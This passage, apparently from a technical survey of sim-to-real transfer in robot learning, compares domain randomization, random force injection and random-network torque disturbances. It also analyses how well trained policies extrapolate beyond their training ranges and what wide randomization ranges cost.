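$$M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q) + G(q) + \tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{output}}.$$

Here $q$ stands for the joint angles, $\dot q$ for their speeds and $\ddot q$ for their accelerations. $M$ describes how mass is distributed over the body, $C$ collects the forces that arise from the motion itself, $G$ is gravity, $\tau_{\text{contact}}$ comes from the ground, and $\tau_{\text{output}}$ is the torque that the motors deliver. Randomizing the parameters $\xi$ changes each term. Write every term as its nominal value, with a bar, plus a deviation, with a tilde, and write the delivered torque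 as the commanded torque $\tau_{\text{input}}$ plus a motor error $\tilde\tau_{\text{actuator}}$. Moving all the deviations to the right-hand side gives

$$\bar M\ddot q + \bar C + \bar G + \bar\tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{input}} + \tau_{DR}(s;\xi),$$

$$\tau_{DR} = \tilde\tau_{\text{actuator}} - \big(\tilde M\ddot q + \tilde C + \tilde G + \tilde\tau_{\text{contact}}\big).$$

A robot with randomized parameters therefore moves exactly like the nominal robot with an extra torque $\tau_{DR}$ on its joints. The simulator's equations fix the form of that torque's dependence on the robot's state $s$, and the random draw sets only the coefficients.

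Suppose the simulator models friction in a joint as damping, a resistance proportional to speed, and training randomizes the damping coefficient $\tilde c$. The damping torque is then $-\tilde c\,\dot q$, which is zero whenever the joint is at rest. A real geared joint may need 5 newton-meters to start turning and less once it moves. No value of $\tilde c$ reproduces that behavior, so widening its range doesn't help.

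Cha and colleagues define $\mathcal{F}_{DR}$ as the set of torque functions that the randomized simulator can generate. They conclude that transfer requires this set to contain the torque function that accounts for the difference between the real robot and the nominal one. The set is small partly because simulators often do not let the designer change parameters such as contact softness during training. Simulators' motor models are also too simple to reproduce effects such as friction that falls as a joint starts to move, or the lag and flex of certain gears.

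The coverage argument needs this requirement, but a policy can still succeed outside the set if its ordinary corrections suit the new torque. The team's randomized policies walked on their real robot, whose motors drive the joints through gears of a kind that the team says simulators model badly.

### Why random forces can replace random parameters

If a missing effect amounts to an extra torque, a designer can randomize the torque directly. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) tested this method, random force injection, in its own right. At every time step, the simulator draws a random force from a range centered on zero for each direction in which the robot or an object can move, and adds it to the equation of motion. The designer sets only the widths of these ranges.

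The reasoning is that different causes can lead to the same state. A puck that slides too far because real friction is lower than simulated friction ends up in the same place as one that a random force pushed too far. A policy that has learned to bring back the second puck can bring back the first without identifying the cause. Valassakis and colleagues describe the aim as making the states visited in simulation diverse enough to include those that occur in reality.

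The comparison used a real seven-jointed Sawyer arm. Domain randomization had between 31 and 67 parameters to set, depending on the task, and took several days to tune. Random forces had 7 to 13 and took a few hours. Among policies without memory, those trained with random forces reached a target point in 18 of 21 trials, against 13 for domain randomization and 4 for no randomization. In pushing a puck to a target, the counts were 17, 7 and 4. Almost nothing worked in a third task, where the arm tilted a plate so that a puck slid to a goal. The random-force policy succeeded in one of seven trials and dropped the puck in four.

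These results somewhat overstate the advantage of random forces. The randomized pushing policy solved only 55 percent of its own simulated trials, so it had not fully learned the task under that much variation, and more tuning might have helped. Valassakis and colleagues allowed two rounds of adjustment after training and found no strong overall winner. They concluded that random forces did no worse than the alternatives and took much less work.

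A random force that changes at every step does not resemble every missing effect. If the simulator adds a torque to one joint, drawn anew at each step from between −10 and 10 newton-meters, the torques largely cancel, and their sum after 50 steps is typically around 41. A load missing from the simulator that pulls at a steady 10 newton-meters adds up to 500 over the same period. Training with the random torques therefore doesn't give the policy practice at resisting a constant pull.

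Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, addressed this with a torque offset that the simulator draws once per episode and then keeps. The motor controller on their robots computes a torque from the difference between the target angle $q^*$ and the actual angle, multiplied by a gain $K_p$, minus a damping term. With an offset $\tau_o$, this becomes

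$$\tau = K_p(q^* - q) - K_d\dot q + \tau_o = K_p\Big(q^* + \frac{\tau_o}{K_p} - q\Big) - K_d\dot q,$$

so the offset has the same effect as shifting the target angle. With the gain of 80 that they used on ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, an offset of 20 newton-meters shifts the target by a quarter of a radian, or about 14 degrees. An unexpected load on the leg or a badly calibrated joint causes a similar displacement. In their preferred version, half of the simulated robots receive the constant offset and the other half receive the changing torques.

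They trained the policies in Isaac Gym and tested them in RaiSim, using a separate model of the robot's spring-loaded motors that the policies had not been trained with. The robot had to climb onto 50 random staircases while they changed one condition at a time. Body mass, for instance, ranged from 22 to 65 kg, although training had used only 27 kg. Plain random forces did worst of the methods tested. Adding the offset improved the success rate by 53 percent on average when mass varied, and the improvement was larger when they mounted a robot arm on the body without modeling it. The policies with offsets performed close to one trained with extensive domain randomization and a learned motor model, and sometimes better. The constant offset did about as well by itself as in the mixture, which suggests that, for these loads, it mattered most that the disturbance was persistent.

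Motor delay is a harder case. Campanaro and colleagues argue that changing torques make a joint reach its target earlier or later and so imitate delay. But *HiLo* (2025), a project on human-like walking with a heavier robot, reports that the same kind of force injection fails to account for the slow response of a humanoid's motors when its lower body carries a high load, so its training also includes a random delay. The torque equation suggests a reason. A motor that responds $d$ seconds late delivers $\tau(t-d)$ instead of $\tau(t)$, so the torque error is $\tau(t-d)-\tau(t)$. This error is largest when the policy changes its command quickly, and it works against the change. Independent random torques do not have this relation to the command, which also caused the instability in the toy controller with an unmodeled delay.

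Stronger forces also have drawbacks. In *HiLo*, a larger range of forces made the policy more robust, but its actions became less smooth and harder for the motors to follow. Campanaro and colleagues found that even small random forces on ANYmal's body, above about 5 newtons, led to a gait in which the robot bounced on all four legs. The gait withstood shoves but wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot, so they restricted the disturbances to the joints.

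### Torques from random neural networks

Cha and colleagues made the disturbance depend on the robot's state. At the start of each simulated episode, the program creates a small neural network with random weights. The network takes in the robot's joint angles, speeds, foot contacts and other state variables, and outputs an extra torque for each joint and a force on the body. The weights are untrained and stay fixed for the whole episode, so within an episode the same state always produces the same disturbance.

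The policy therefore practices on robots that each behave abnormally in their own consistent way, and its memory of past observations lets it adjust to the robot in the current episode. The team limited the extra torque to 50 newton-meters per joint and the force on the body to 80 newtons. They also built the network so that an input of zero gives an output of zero, because they assumed that a simulator is most accurate when the robot is motionless, unpowered and out of contact. They applied these disturbances to only half of the simulated robots so that the policy could learn a proper gait from the other half.

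The network replaces randomization of friction, masses and motor strength, but not delay. Every method in the comparison included a random delay of up to 10 milliseconds. The robot was TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg. Each policy trained on 983 million simulated decisions, equivalent to about 91 days at the robot's rate of 125 decisions per second.

### What happened when the physics changed

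The team compared their method with domain randomization and a version of random force injection, usually training each policy three times from different random starting points. They trained the policies in Isaac Gym and first tested them in MuJoCo with nominal physics. The team reported that all three methods followed commands about equally well there. The root-mean-square error in forward speed was 0.20 m/s for domain randomization, 0.14 for random forces and 0.13 for the team's random networks, but domain randomization had the smallest error in turning.

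They then gave every joint a spring that pulls it back toward its starting angle, with a stiffness of 250 newton-meters per radian. None of the policies had trained with such springs. The table gives the average forward speed when the commanded speed was 0.8 m/s.

| Condition in the second simulator | Domain randomization | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
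| Joint damping and friction at the top of the randomized range | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Added springs | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

With springs added, two of the three domain-randomized policies collapsed and the third stood still. The policies trained with random networks kept walking, but at less than half the commanded speed. They were substantially robust to an effect that training did not include, but their gait was unsatisfactory.

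The test favors the new method because the missing effect had roughly the form of the training disturbances. The springs apply a torque that grows as the joint moves away from its starting angle, and the random networks also compute their torques partly from joint angles. However, a spring this stiff reaches the 50 newton-meter limit on the training disturbances once the joint has turned 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and the larger torques beyond that angle may explain part of the lost speed.

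The first row of the table is also odd because it conflicts with the nominal test. The domain-randomized policies fell 0.38 m/s short of the command on an unmodified robot, but the nominal test's root-mean-square error of 0.20 m/s allows an average shortfall of at most 0.20 m/s. If the table is right, domain randomization was already doing badly before the springs were added, so the last row exaggerates their effect.

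A second test changed the contact with the ground by combining softer ground, rough terrain, and feet of a different shape and mass. It ran for 60 seconds at the same commanded speed. All three domain-randomized policies collapsed within six seconds. Two of the three policies trained with random forces fell, after 12 and 52 seconds. All three trained with random networks lasted the full 60 seconds, at an average of 0.47 m/s. Because the test made all three changes at once, it is unclear which of them caused the falls.

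The third test introduced parametric mismatch by widening the ranges of the simulator's own parameters by 10 percent. It used 2,048 simulated robots, each running for 20 seconds. Domain randomization succeeded in 94.1 percent of runs inside its training ranges and 89.5 percent in the wider ones. The success rates were 99.7 and 98.4 percent for random networks, and 82.3 and 77.9 percent for random forces.

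The result inside the training ranges is more surprising, because the policies trained with random networks, without varied friction or masses, still beat the policies trained on exactly those variations. When the ranges were widened, however, the best method's failures rose from 6 robots to 33, proportionally more than the rise from 120 to 216 for domain randomization. The ranges were also not all widened by 10 percent. The listed test range for link masses extends the training range by a tenth, but the one for joint controller stiffness runs from 0.45 to 1.55 times normal, far beyond the widest training range the team tried, 0.85 to 1.15.

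The team tested domain randomization with three sets of ranges. In the nominal test, the error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 with the reference ranges that they used elsewhere, and 0.27 with wide ones. The reference ranges were therefore a reasonable choice for nominal walking. The comparison does not show whether the wide ranges, though less accurate than the reference ranges in this test, would have kept the robot upright on soft ground.

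The final test used the real TOCABI. On a somewhat uneven and slippery laboratory floor, policies from all three methods walked without further training and followed commands about equally well. The team then fitted feet that were 3 kg heavier and had different contact properties, mounted extra batteries on the body, and sent the robot across a soft gym mat 6 cm thick at 0.4 m/s. The domain-randomized policies fell in every case. Some of the policies trained with random forces fell or veered off badly. All the policies trained with random networks crossed the mat. The test covered only three policies per method on one mat, but the results agree with the simulated tests and come from a real surface.

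Cha and colleagues developed the method that performed best, chose the missing effects and implemented the two methods they compared it with. Their version of random force injection probably affected the result, because it replaced the constant torque offset with a random scaling of motor strength by up to 20 percent. Scaling adds little when the commanded torque is small, whereas the offset is always present, and the offset produced the improvement in the ANYmal experiments. Their random-force policies did worse than domain randomization in the widened ranges, while those of Campanaro and colleagues roughly matched it. The comparison would be more convincing if someone else ran it and chose the missing physics after training had ended.

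### A larger family, with limits of its own

Random networks produce many torque functions that no setting of the simulator's parameters can produce. However, they cannot produce torques above the limit, and they only roughly model effects that depend on the past, because each network computes its torque from the current state and the previous action. For example, the flex in a worn gear depends on the direction from which the joint arrived, and a late motor command depends on earlier commands. The team kept a separate random delay for late commands. The method enlarges the modeled family, but the designer still decides how far it extends by choosing the networks' inputs and limits.

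Still, the designer no longer has to identify the missing effect. Someone who has never thought of joint springs can train a policy that walks with them, provided the springs act on the body as a moderate force. Many errors in modeling a robot's own body act this way, including errors in friction, load, and soft contact. For these factors, it matters much less whether the designer knew they were missing from the model.

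Coverage alone probably does not explain the success. Each random network has at least 2,900 weights, so the chance of drawing one that closely matches a particular real effect is negligible. The worst-case guarantee of Chen and colleagues weakens as draws near the real system become rarer, so it should promise almost nothing here. More likely, the policy learns a way of walking that recovers from many torques and uses its memory to counteract whichever one persists, even if it never trained on that torque. The experiments therefore support something close to the optimistic view of randomization.

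The explanation also shows where the method should fail. The policy learns to respond to every pull by staying upright and moving on, so training with more varied torques will not help it with the packing strap tied to a loaded rack. Extra torques also do not simulate a camera misreading a glass door or a person grabbing the robot. The tests of random networks did not include events like these.

### When one wrong parameter compensates for another

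Varying or adjusting one parameter can also make up for an error in another. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) tested this with the simulated hopper in *DROPO*. Their method, like the one Fickinger and colleagues studied, fits a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters to recorded motions and trains a policy on draws from it. They made the torso 1 kg too light in the training simulator and let the fitting program adjust only the masses of the other three body parts, using eight seconds of motion from the correct simulator.

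| Body part | True mass | Mean after fitting | Standard deviation after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 3.53 kg | 2.53 kg (fixed, wrong) | none |
| Thigh | 3.93 kg | 4.71 kg | 0.67 kg |
| Lower leg | 2.71 kg | 3.18 kg | 0.21 kg |
| Foot | 5.09 kg | 4.39 kg | 0.83 kg |

The thigh and lower leg became heavier and the foot lighter, which restored about half of the missing kilogram and moved weight up the body. None of the three mean masses matched the true value. When the torso was correct, the same program had recovered all the masses almost exactly and with almost no spread. With the wrong torso, no single set of masses could reproduce all the recorded motions, so the program widened the distribution to cover them.

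Policies trained on this distribution performed almost as well in the correct simulator as a policy trained there directly. An earlier method that fits only a single best value for each mass also shifted the masses, but its policies did much worse. Another method produced very wide distributions around poorly fitted means, and its policies hopped successfully but slowly. Policies trained on uniform ranges picked at random did well only occasionally. In this test, good performance required both shifting the masses and varying them around the shifted values.

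Compensation of this kind holds only for motions like the recorded ones. For example, a joint might have an inertia of 2 kg·m² and a weak spring of 20 newton-meters per radian that the simulator lacks. When the joint swings back and forth once per second, the spring's torque is exactly proportional to the acceleration, so a simulator without the spring reproduces the motion perfectly with an inertia of 1.49 kg·m². At two swings per second, the right value is 1.87. At one swing every two seconds, it is slightly below zero, which is physically impossible. A program that fits recordings of the two faster swings would return inertias between 1.49 and 1.87, and a policy trained on that range would have no protection at slow speeds. The range would look like ordinary uncertainty about mass, with no sign of a missing spring.

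The spread the program reports also depends on a setting that divides the mismatch between measurement noise and real variation. Tiboni and colleagues note that with a low value the distribution becomes too wide and may fit noise, while a high value shrinks it toward a single point. They choose the value at which the simulator's average error stops improving. The spread helps only if the policy can react to what happens. When a real robot arm hit a hockey puck toward a target in a single stroke, with no chance to correct, a fitted distribution did no better than single fitted values.

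The missing kilogram was a wrong value in correct equations, and the other masses were well suited to offsetting it. A heavier thigh can partly make up for a torso that is too light, but no change in mass can reproduce the effect of a foot sinking into soft ground. The experiment therefore shows compensation only for a mild modeling error.

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* reports results that look less favorable to randomization. It tests policies on a simulated pendulum with a hidden mass and length, using negative scores where values closer to zero are better. With no measurements, policies scored about −771. Policies trained at values fitted to ten short recordings of the hidden pendulum scored −344, and forty more recordings improved the score only to −337. Spreading the training by 50 percent around the fitted values worsened the score by 165 to 198 points.

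The study also tried a wide range that included the true mass and length, without measuring either. The single policy had to handle every plausible pendulum and was mediocre on the actual one, scoring −749, which was not meaningfully better than with a wrong guess. Undertraining may explain some of this, because all policies trained for the same 75,000 steps and a wide range is harder to learn. Without data, a wide range helped only when the true pendulum was much further from the initial guess.

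This test contained no structural mismatch, as the paper cautions. According to the paper, breadth should be more useful when friction, gear play, delays or contacts are missing from the equations, and random forces did better in the work of Valassakis and colleagues because such errors were present on a real arm. The result does not show what happens if the hidden pendulum has a sticky bearing or a rod that bends. Even unlimited recordings would then yield a mass and a length that are wrong in some other motion.

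## Simulation experiments inside and beyond the training ranges

After training a policy on a range of friction values, researchers can test it directly in simulation at values outside that range. Such experiments measure how far robustness extends for factors that someone has already identified.

### Three kinds of new condition

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides a scheme for sorting these experiments. It describes each condition by a context, a complete set of simulator parameters that stays fixed for an episode. Researchers train a policy on one set of contexts and test it on another.

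Testing the warehouse robot at a friction of 0.73 with 7 percent extra mass is interpolation, because both values lie inside their training ranges, even if training never drew that exact pair. Testing it on the wet loading ramp is extrapolation. A test is combinatorial interpolation if it combines values that training included only separately. For example, if the designer varied friction only at normal mass, and mass only at normal friction, a heavy robot on a slippery floor would be a new combination.

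Independent random draws can produce every combination, but some combinations are rare. A heavy load, a slippery floor and a delayed motor response, each in the worst tenth of its range, occur together in only one episode in a thousand.

Whether a new combination of factor values counts as extrapolation depends on the definition. Kirk and colleagues count a context as extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If training varies a robot's mass and the floor's friction one at a time, the contexts form a cross, and their hull is a diamond that covers half of the square spanned by the two ranges. The heaviest robot on the most slippery floor is outside the diamond, although training included both values. With ten factors varied one at a time, the hull covers only about one part in 3.6 million of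 the box spanned by the ranges, so nearly every new combination counts as extrapolation.

Kirk and colleagues also discuss the generalization gap, which is the average return in training minus the average return in the test. The gap means little without the test score, because a policy that acts at random is equally bad in both and so usually has a gap of about zero. Little of the early work they surveyed concerned physics. Of the 55 test environments they listed, 42 varied the starting situation, 19 varied the dynamics, and only one varied the dynamics alone.

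### A slightly larger box is mostly new

Suppose a designer varies ten parameters and then tests the policy with every range 10 percent wider, half of the extra width at each end. The friction range of 0.4 to 1.1 becomes 0.365 to 1.135. A value drawn from the wider range falls inside the old one with probability $1/1.1$, or about 91 percent. All ten values fall inside their old ranges with probability

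$$\left(\frac{1}{1.1}\right)^{10} \approx 0.39,$$

so about 61 percent of the test conditions are outside the training box. With the 95 parameters that Peng and colleagues varied, only about one condition in 8,600 would lie inside.

The share of test conditions outside the training box is a poor measure of difficulty, which depends on how far out the values are and how many are out together. In a typical new condition, only one or two of the ten parameters are out of range, each by at most 5 percent of the range's width. All ten would be out of range in only about one of every 26 billion random draws from the wider box. These small departures probably explain why the success rates of Cha and colleagues' simulated humanoids fell by only one to five percentage points when the ranges grew by a nominal 10 percent.

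### Early results from simulated control tasks

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) used the harder design, moving every parameter out of range at once. They varied two or three parameters in each of six simulated tasks. In one task, a two-legged running robot called a "half-cheetah" had to travel 20 meters. For training, they drew motor power from 0.7–1.1 (the default was 0.9) and also varied torso density and joint friction. For the extreme version, they drew power from 0.5–0.7 or 1.1–1.3 and moved the other two parameters outside their training ranges in the same way.

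The researchers trained the policies for 15,000 episodes, tested them on 1,000, and repeated the whole procedure five times. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for A2C, a standard learning algorithm, using a simple network without memory.

| Task | Trained and tested with fixed parameters | Trained and tested inside the ranges | Extrapolation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 100 | 100 | 94 |
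| Hold a pendulum upright | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Push a car up a hill | 80 | 84 | 90 |
| Swing up a two-link pendulum | 89 | 73 | 67 |
| Run 20 m as a half-cheetah | 85 | 92 | 41 |
| Hop 20 m on one leg | 15 | 11 | 2 |

Averaged over the tasks, the standard algorithms A2C and PPO scored 77 and 71 percent inside the ranges, and 64 and 48 percent on extrapolation. Packer and colleagues also tried two methods designed to generalize better. EPOpt, which trains on the worst-performing runs, raised PPO's scores to 85 and 59 percent but barely learned when combined with A2C. RL², which gives the policy a memory that lasts over several episodes in the same simulator, often failed to learn even with fixed parameters. Training a standard algorithm on varied simulators usually worked better than using either method.

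The extrapolation score does not isolate how well randomized training works outside its ranges. It is the geometric mean of three success rates, and only one of them measures this. The other two come from policies trained with fixed parameters and tested in the randomized and extreme versions. A score of 41 is therefore possible whether the policy trained with randomization succeeds in every extreme test or in only about 7 percent of them.

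The size of the drop also reflects the ranges, which the researchers set by hand so that a policy trained with fixed parameters would struggle in the randomized version and fail in the extreme one. The car on the hill had an easier task outside the training ranges, because many of its extreme settings paired a strong push with a light car. For the half-cheetah, the researchers did not test three quarters of the conditions between the default and the outer limits, because those conditions put one or two parameters out of range and left the rest inside.

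These results are from 2018, and the training was short by current standards. Even at 1,000 steps per episode, 15,000 episodes come to 15 million decisions, compared with 983 million for the humanoid policies of Cha and colleagues. The half-cheetah videos suggest how variation can help beyond the training ranges. Cheetahs trained in varied simulators leaned forward, took shorter, stiffer strides, and could recover after falling on their faces. This gait was slower but suited many kinds of disturbance.

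### A quadruped that went well past its training

More recent robots have extrapolated much further beyond their training ranges. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, trained a simulated Unitree Go1 to cross slopes, stairs, gaps, rough ground and random blocks with 11 different gaits. Each leg is driven by an oscillator, a small program that produces a rhythm. The policy sets how fast and how far each leg swings, the height of the body and how high the feet lift, and a fixed formula converts these settings into joint angles.

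| Condition | Largest value in training | Value in the test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a gap | 0.55 m | 0.80 m | 45% |
| Height of each stair | 0.25 m | 0.40 m | 60% |
| Height of a wall | 0.50 m | 0.55 m | 10% |
| Foot lift, set by hand | 0.12 m | 0.24 m | 100% |

The robot managed all four in simulation. The same policy also walked with a limping gait it had not been trained on, and it controlled a simulated Unitree B2, which weighs five times as much as the Go1. On a physical robot, it crossed a 0.7 m gap. Bellegarda and Ijspeert present these as demonstrations without success rates, so the results show that the policy can do these things but not how reliably.

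The 60 percent result on stairs is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears. Training also included random blocks with height differences of up to 0.5 m, so the robot had practiced single steps taller than 0.4 m, though not a whole flight of them. The test was closer to a new combination of tall steps and regular staircases, each of which had appeared in training.

Two features of the setup probably made extrapolation easier. The robot received a height map of the ground around it, a 17-by-11 grid of points spaced 10 cm apart, so it could detect a wider gap before reaching it. A height map does not show friction, so a policy can detect a slippery floor only when a foot slides. The policy also chose new leg movements 33 times per second, which let it correct a poor landing on the next step.

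The physics of the task changes gradually too, since a wide gap needs the same kind of jump as a narrow one, only longer. Much of the skill was also built in. The oscillators supply the rhythm whatever the terrain, and the formula for joint angles adjusts to leg length. Bellegarda and Ijspeert credit this design for the transfer to larger robots. The policy worked beyond its training ranges because of both the designers' knowledge of walking and the variety of the training terrain.

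### Why good training scores can hide the edge

Spare strength matters as well, and a training score does not measure it. Treat a jumping robot as a point that leaves the ground at a forward speed $v$ and an upward speed $u$. It lands after covering a distance of

$$d = \frac{2vu}{g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At a forward speed of 2 m/s, a gap of 0.55 m requires an upward speed of about 1.35 m/s. Suppose one robot's motors can reach 1.5 m/s and another's can reach 2.0. Both clear every gap in training and have perfect scores. At 0.8 m, which requires 1.96 m/s, the stronger robot still lands on the far side and the weaker one always falls in. (A real quadruped can also reach across with its legs, so it needs less speed than this.)

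Performance falls off sharply here because the motors have a hard limit. Friction produces similar thresholds. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, a robot standing on a ramp steeper than about 11 degrees slides down whatever its policy does, so extrapolation to the wet loading ramp is possible only if the slope is shallower than that.

An engineer could predict the weaker robot's fall by recording how close its motors come to their limits. At the widest training gap, it already uses 90 percent of its available upward speed, while the stronger robot uses 67 percent. The success rate does not show this difference. However, the measurement only helps predict failures caused by a lack of strength, and would not identify a policy that has plenty of torque left but responds to a new condition in the wrong way.

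The older experiments also show that training scores predict extrapolation poorly. In the runs by Packer and colleagues, A2C succeeded in 100 percent of pendulum tests and 92 percent of half-cheetah tests inside the training ranges, but its extrapolation scores were 90 and 41 percent. With fixed parameters, A2C and PPO averaged 78.1 and 78.2 percent, but their extrapolation scores differed by 15 points.

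A policy can also fail inside its training ranges. In simulation, the quadruped failed mostly on the random blocks it had trained on, when it met an obstacle off-center, with a tall block under its left feet and nothing under its right. The controller moves the legs mainly forward and back, so the policy had few ways to recover. More training on blocks might not have helped, because the robot lacked sideways foot placement, which Bellegarda and Ijspeert suggest adding.

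### Five varied factors and one left alone

Experiments that test new values of a factor varied in training don't show whether varying that factor helps with others. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has some of the best data on this, from more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. The policy was a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It learned by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks: clicking a bell, putting a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles.

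The researchers varied five factors in the simulator, singly and in combination. Background textures, lighting and irrelevant objects on the table affect appearance. Camera position, which varied by up to 1 cm, and table height, which varied by up to 3 cm, are spatial. Averaged over the tasks, real-world success was 7 percent with no variation and 38 percent with all five factors varied. Varying one factor alone gave 8 percent for irrelevant objects, 13 for lighting, 15 for backgrounds, 21 for camera position and 27 for table height.

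The researchers then changed one thing at a time in the real scene. The next table gives the success rates, in percent, for the pooled trials from all five tasks.

| Change in the real scene | No variation in training | Only the changed factor varied | Only table height varied | All five varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | not applicable | 42 | 51 |
| New backgrounds | 6 | 17 | 24 | 38 |
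| New lighting | 8 | 17 | 32 | 45 |
| Irrelevant objects added | 4 | 9 | 15 | 25 |
| Different bells, cups and so on | 8 | not varied | 29 | 41 |

A policy trained with only one background but many table heights did better on new backgrounds than a policy trained with many backgrounds. Most of this advantage seems to come from the policy being better at the task on the real robot, since varying the table height more than tripled success even in the unchanged scene (first row). The result is therefore weaker support for the optimistic view of randomization than it appears on its own.

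Comparing each policy with its own success in the unchanged scene separates the two effects. On new backgrounds, the table-height policy kept 58 percent of its unchanged-scene success, while the background policy kept 73 percent. With irrelevant objects on the table, the table-height policy kept 37 percent, and the policy trained with such objects kept 67 percent. Varying a factor during training therefore protected specifically against changes in that factor. The 67 percent figure is rough, because that policy succeeded in only 16 of 120 trials in the unchanged scene.

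None of the five kinds of variation changed the objects to be handled, so the objects are the closest thing in the study to an unvaried factor. When the researchers swapped them, the policy trained without variation and the one trained with varied table heights each kept 69 percent of their success in the unchanged scene. Varying table height made the robot better at the task overall but no more tolerant of unfamiliar objects. Varying all five factors raised the share of success kept to 81 percent. The test mixed familiar objects with new ones of the same type, so success with entirely new objects was probably lower.

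How often the simulator redrew a factor also mattered. When Jin and colleagues changed the background at every simulation step instead of once per episode, success in the unchanged scene rose only from 23 to 26 percent, but success with swapped objects rose from 14 to 23 percent. Varying one factor more often thus improved robustness to another. The researchers think the unrealistic flickering taught the policy to attend to the relevant objects instead of the surroundings, which fits Jakobi's recipe.

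It is less clear why a few centimeters of table height mattered so much. Jin and colleagues argue that spatial variation strengthens the link between what the policy sees and how it moves. Alternatively, the real table and camera may have been positioned slightly differently than in the simulator, and the varied heights may have covered the difference. Measuring the real offsets and simulating them exactly would help distinguish the two explanations.

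Further training by reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised a slightly modified model's average real-world success from 6 to 33 percent, close to the 38 percent that imitation achieved with all five factors varied. Adding variation to the reinforcement learning raised it to 43 percent. One plausible reason reinforcement learning helps is that a policy learning by trial and error gets into awkward positions and has to recover, whereas demonstrations mostly show things going right.

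Jin and colleagues changed only one thing at a time in the real scene, so their results do not cover new combinations, such as a strange tablecloth under colored light. They based this design on an earlier study by Xie and colleagues, which found that most pairs of such factors do not make each other's effects worse. That may not hold for physical factors, since a heavy load and a slippery floor, for example, both leave less grip to spare.

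The study also found that simulation could partly predict real performance. Before the real trials, the researchers tested each policy in simulation under conditions outside its training, such as unseen textures and shifted cameras. Averaged over the five tasks, the simulated scores ranked all ten training recipes in the same order as the real trials, and real success was 11 to 15 points lower for every recipe. The simulated scores were much less reliable for individual tasks. With all five factors varied, the policy clicked the bell in 54 percent of simulated tests and 50 percent of real ones, but it hit the block with the hammer in 49 percent of simulated tests and only 12 percent of real ones.

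## Measurements of what wide ranges cost

Designers could avoid most extrapolation by training on ranges so wide that few real conditions fall outside them, but wide ranges can make a policy worse for three reasons. One policy has to compromise between robots that need different actions, learning gets slower or fails, and some random draws describe robots or floors that cannot exist, which teaches the policy the wrong behavior. These problems have different remedies, so it matters which one is responsible when a policy does badly.

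### Compromise, slow learning and impossible draws

Suppose the warehouse robot must be able to stop within half a meter when a person steps into the aisle. Its highest safe speed is

$$v = \sqrt{2\mu g d},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $g$ is gravity and $d$ is the stopping distance. That gives 3.3 m/s on a floor with a coefficient of 1.1 and 2.0 m/s at 0.4. If the policy cannot tell floors apart and a collision costs a lot of reward, it has to move at 2.0 m/s everywhere. Extending the range down to 0.2, to cover the wet loading ramp, lowers the safe speed to 1.4 m/s. The robot then gives up another 30 percent of its speed on dry floors, where the caution gains nothing. More training would not help, because slow walking is the best policy for that range. The toy controller with a wide range paid a similar price when it corrected the nominal robot's error more slowly.

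Wide ranges can also make learning harder, so the algorithm may not find a good policy even if one exists. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns that broad randomization can slow training or lower final performance, especially when many parameters vary. *Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC for Flying-Capacitor Three-Level Boost Converters* (2026) trained neural networks to imitate a slower, optimizing controller for a power converter, with ranges set to 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100 percent of their full width. Each network made 40 passes through its training data. Ranges of 30 to 50 percent gave the best balance of errors. The widest ranges did not reliably improve average performance and could worsen the response to sudden changes, which the paper attributes to a harder function for the network to learn. The converter's efficiency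 hardly changed at any width, so measuring efficiency alone would not have revealed the problem.

A program that draws related quantities independently can produce impossible combinations. Static friction is the grip of a surface before it starts to slide, and dynamic friction is its grip while sliding, which cannot be higher. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) describes how Isaac Lab, a common training toolkit, draws both from their ranges and lowers the dynamic value to the static one whenever it is higher. When both ranges are 0.5 to 1.2, this happens in half of the draws. Those simulated tires lose no grip when they begin to skid, so a policy trained on them may learn that skids are easier to stop than they are. Jenelten and colleagues instead draw the dynamic value first and then a static value between it and 1.2. Lee's general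 advice is to use plausible ranges and respect the dependencies between parameters.

A drop in performance at wide ranges could come from compromise across simulators, too little training or unrealistic draws, and most comparisons of range widths do not separate these causes. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four widths against no randomization on simulated control tasks, using 15 fixed test environments. When the test environments were centered on the nominal one, narrow randomization often beat none, and broader ranges could reduce the gain. Cha and colleagues also found the lowest error in forward speed at the middle of three widths. A researcher could look for the cause of such a drop by training for longer, or by training a specialist on one simulator and measuring how much better it does there.

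### A quadruped that walked without randomization

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), Xie, Da and colleagues reported a case in which varying the physics was mostly a disadvantage. They trained a small neural network without memory to control the Laikago, a four-legged robot from Unitree. The network adjusted a rough gait in which the feet rose and fell in a regular rhythm while the body moved forward at constant speed. Training used 1,600 simulated robots at once, all with the same physical parameters, and at most 240 million samples, which took six to eight hours on one graphics card.

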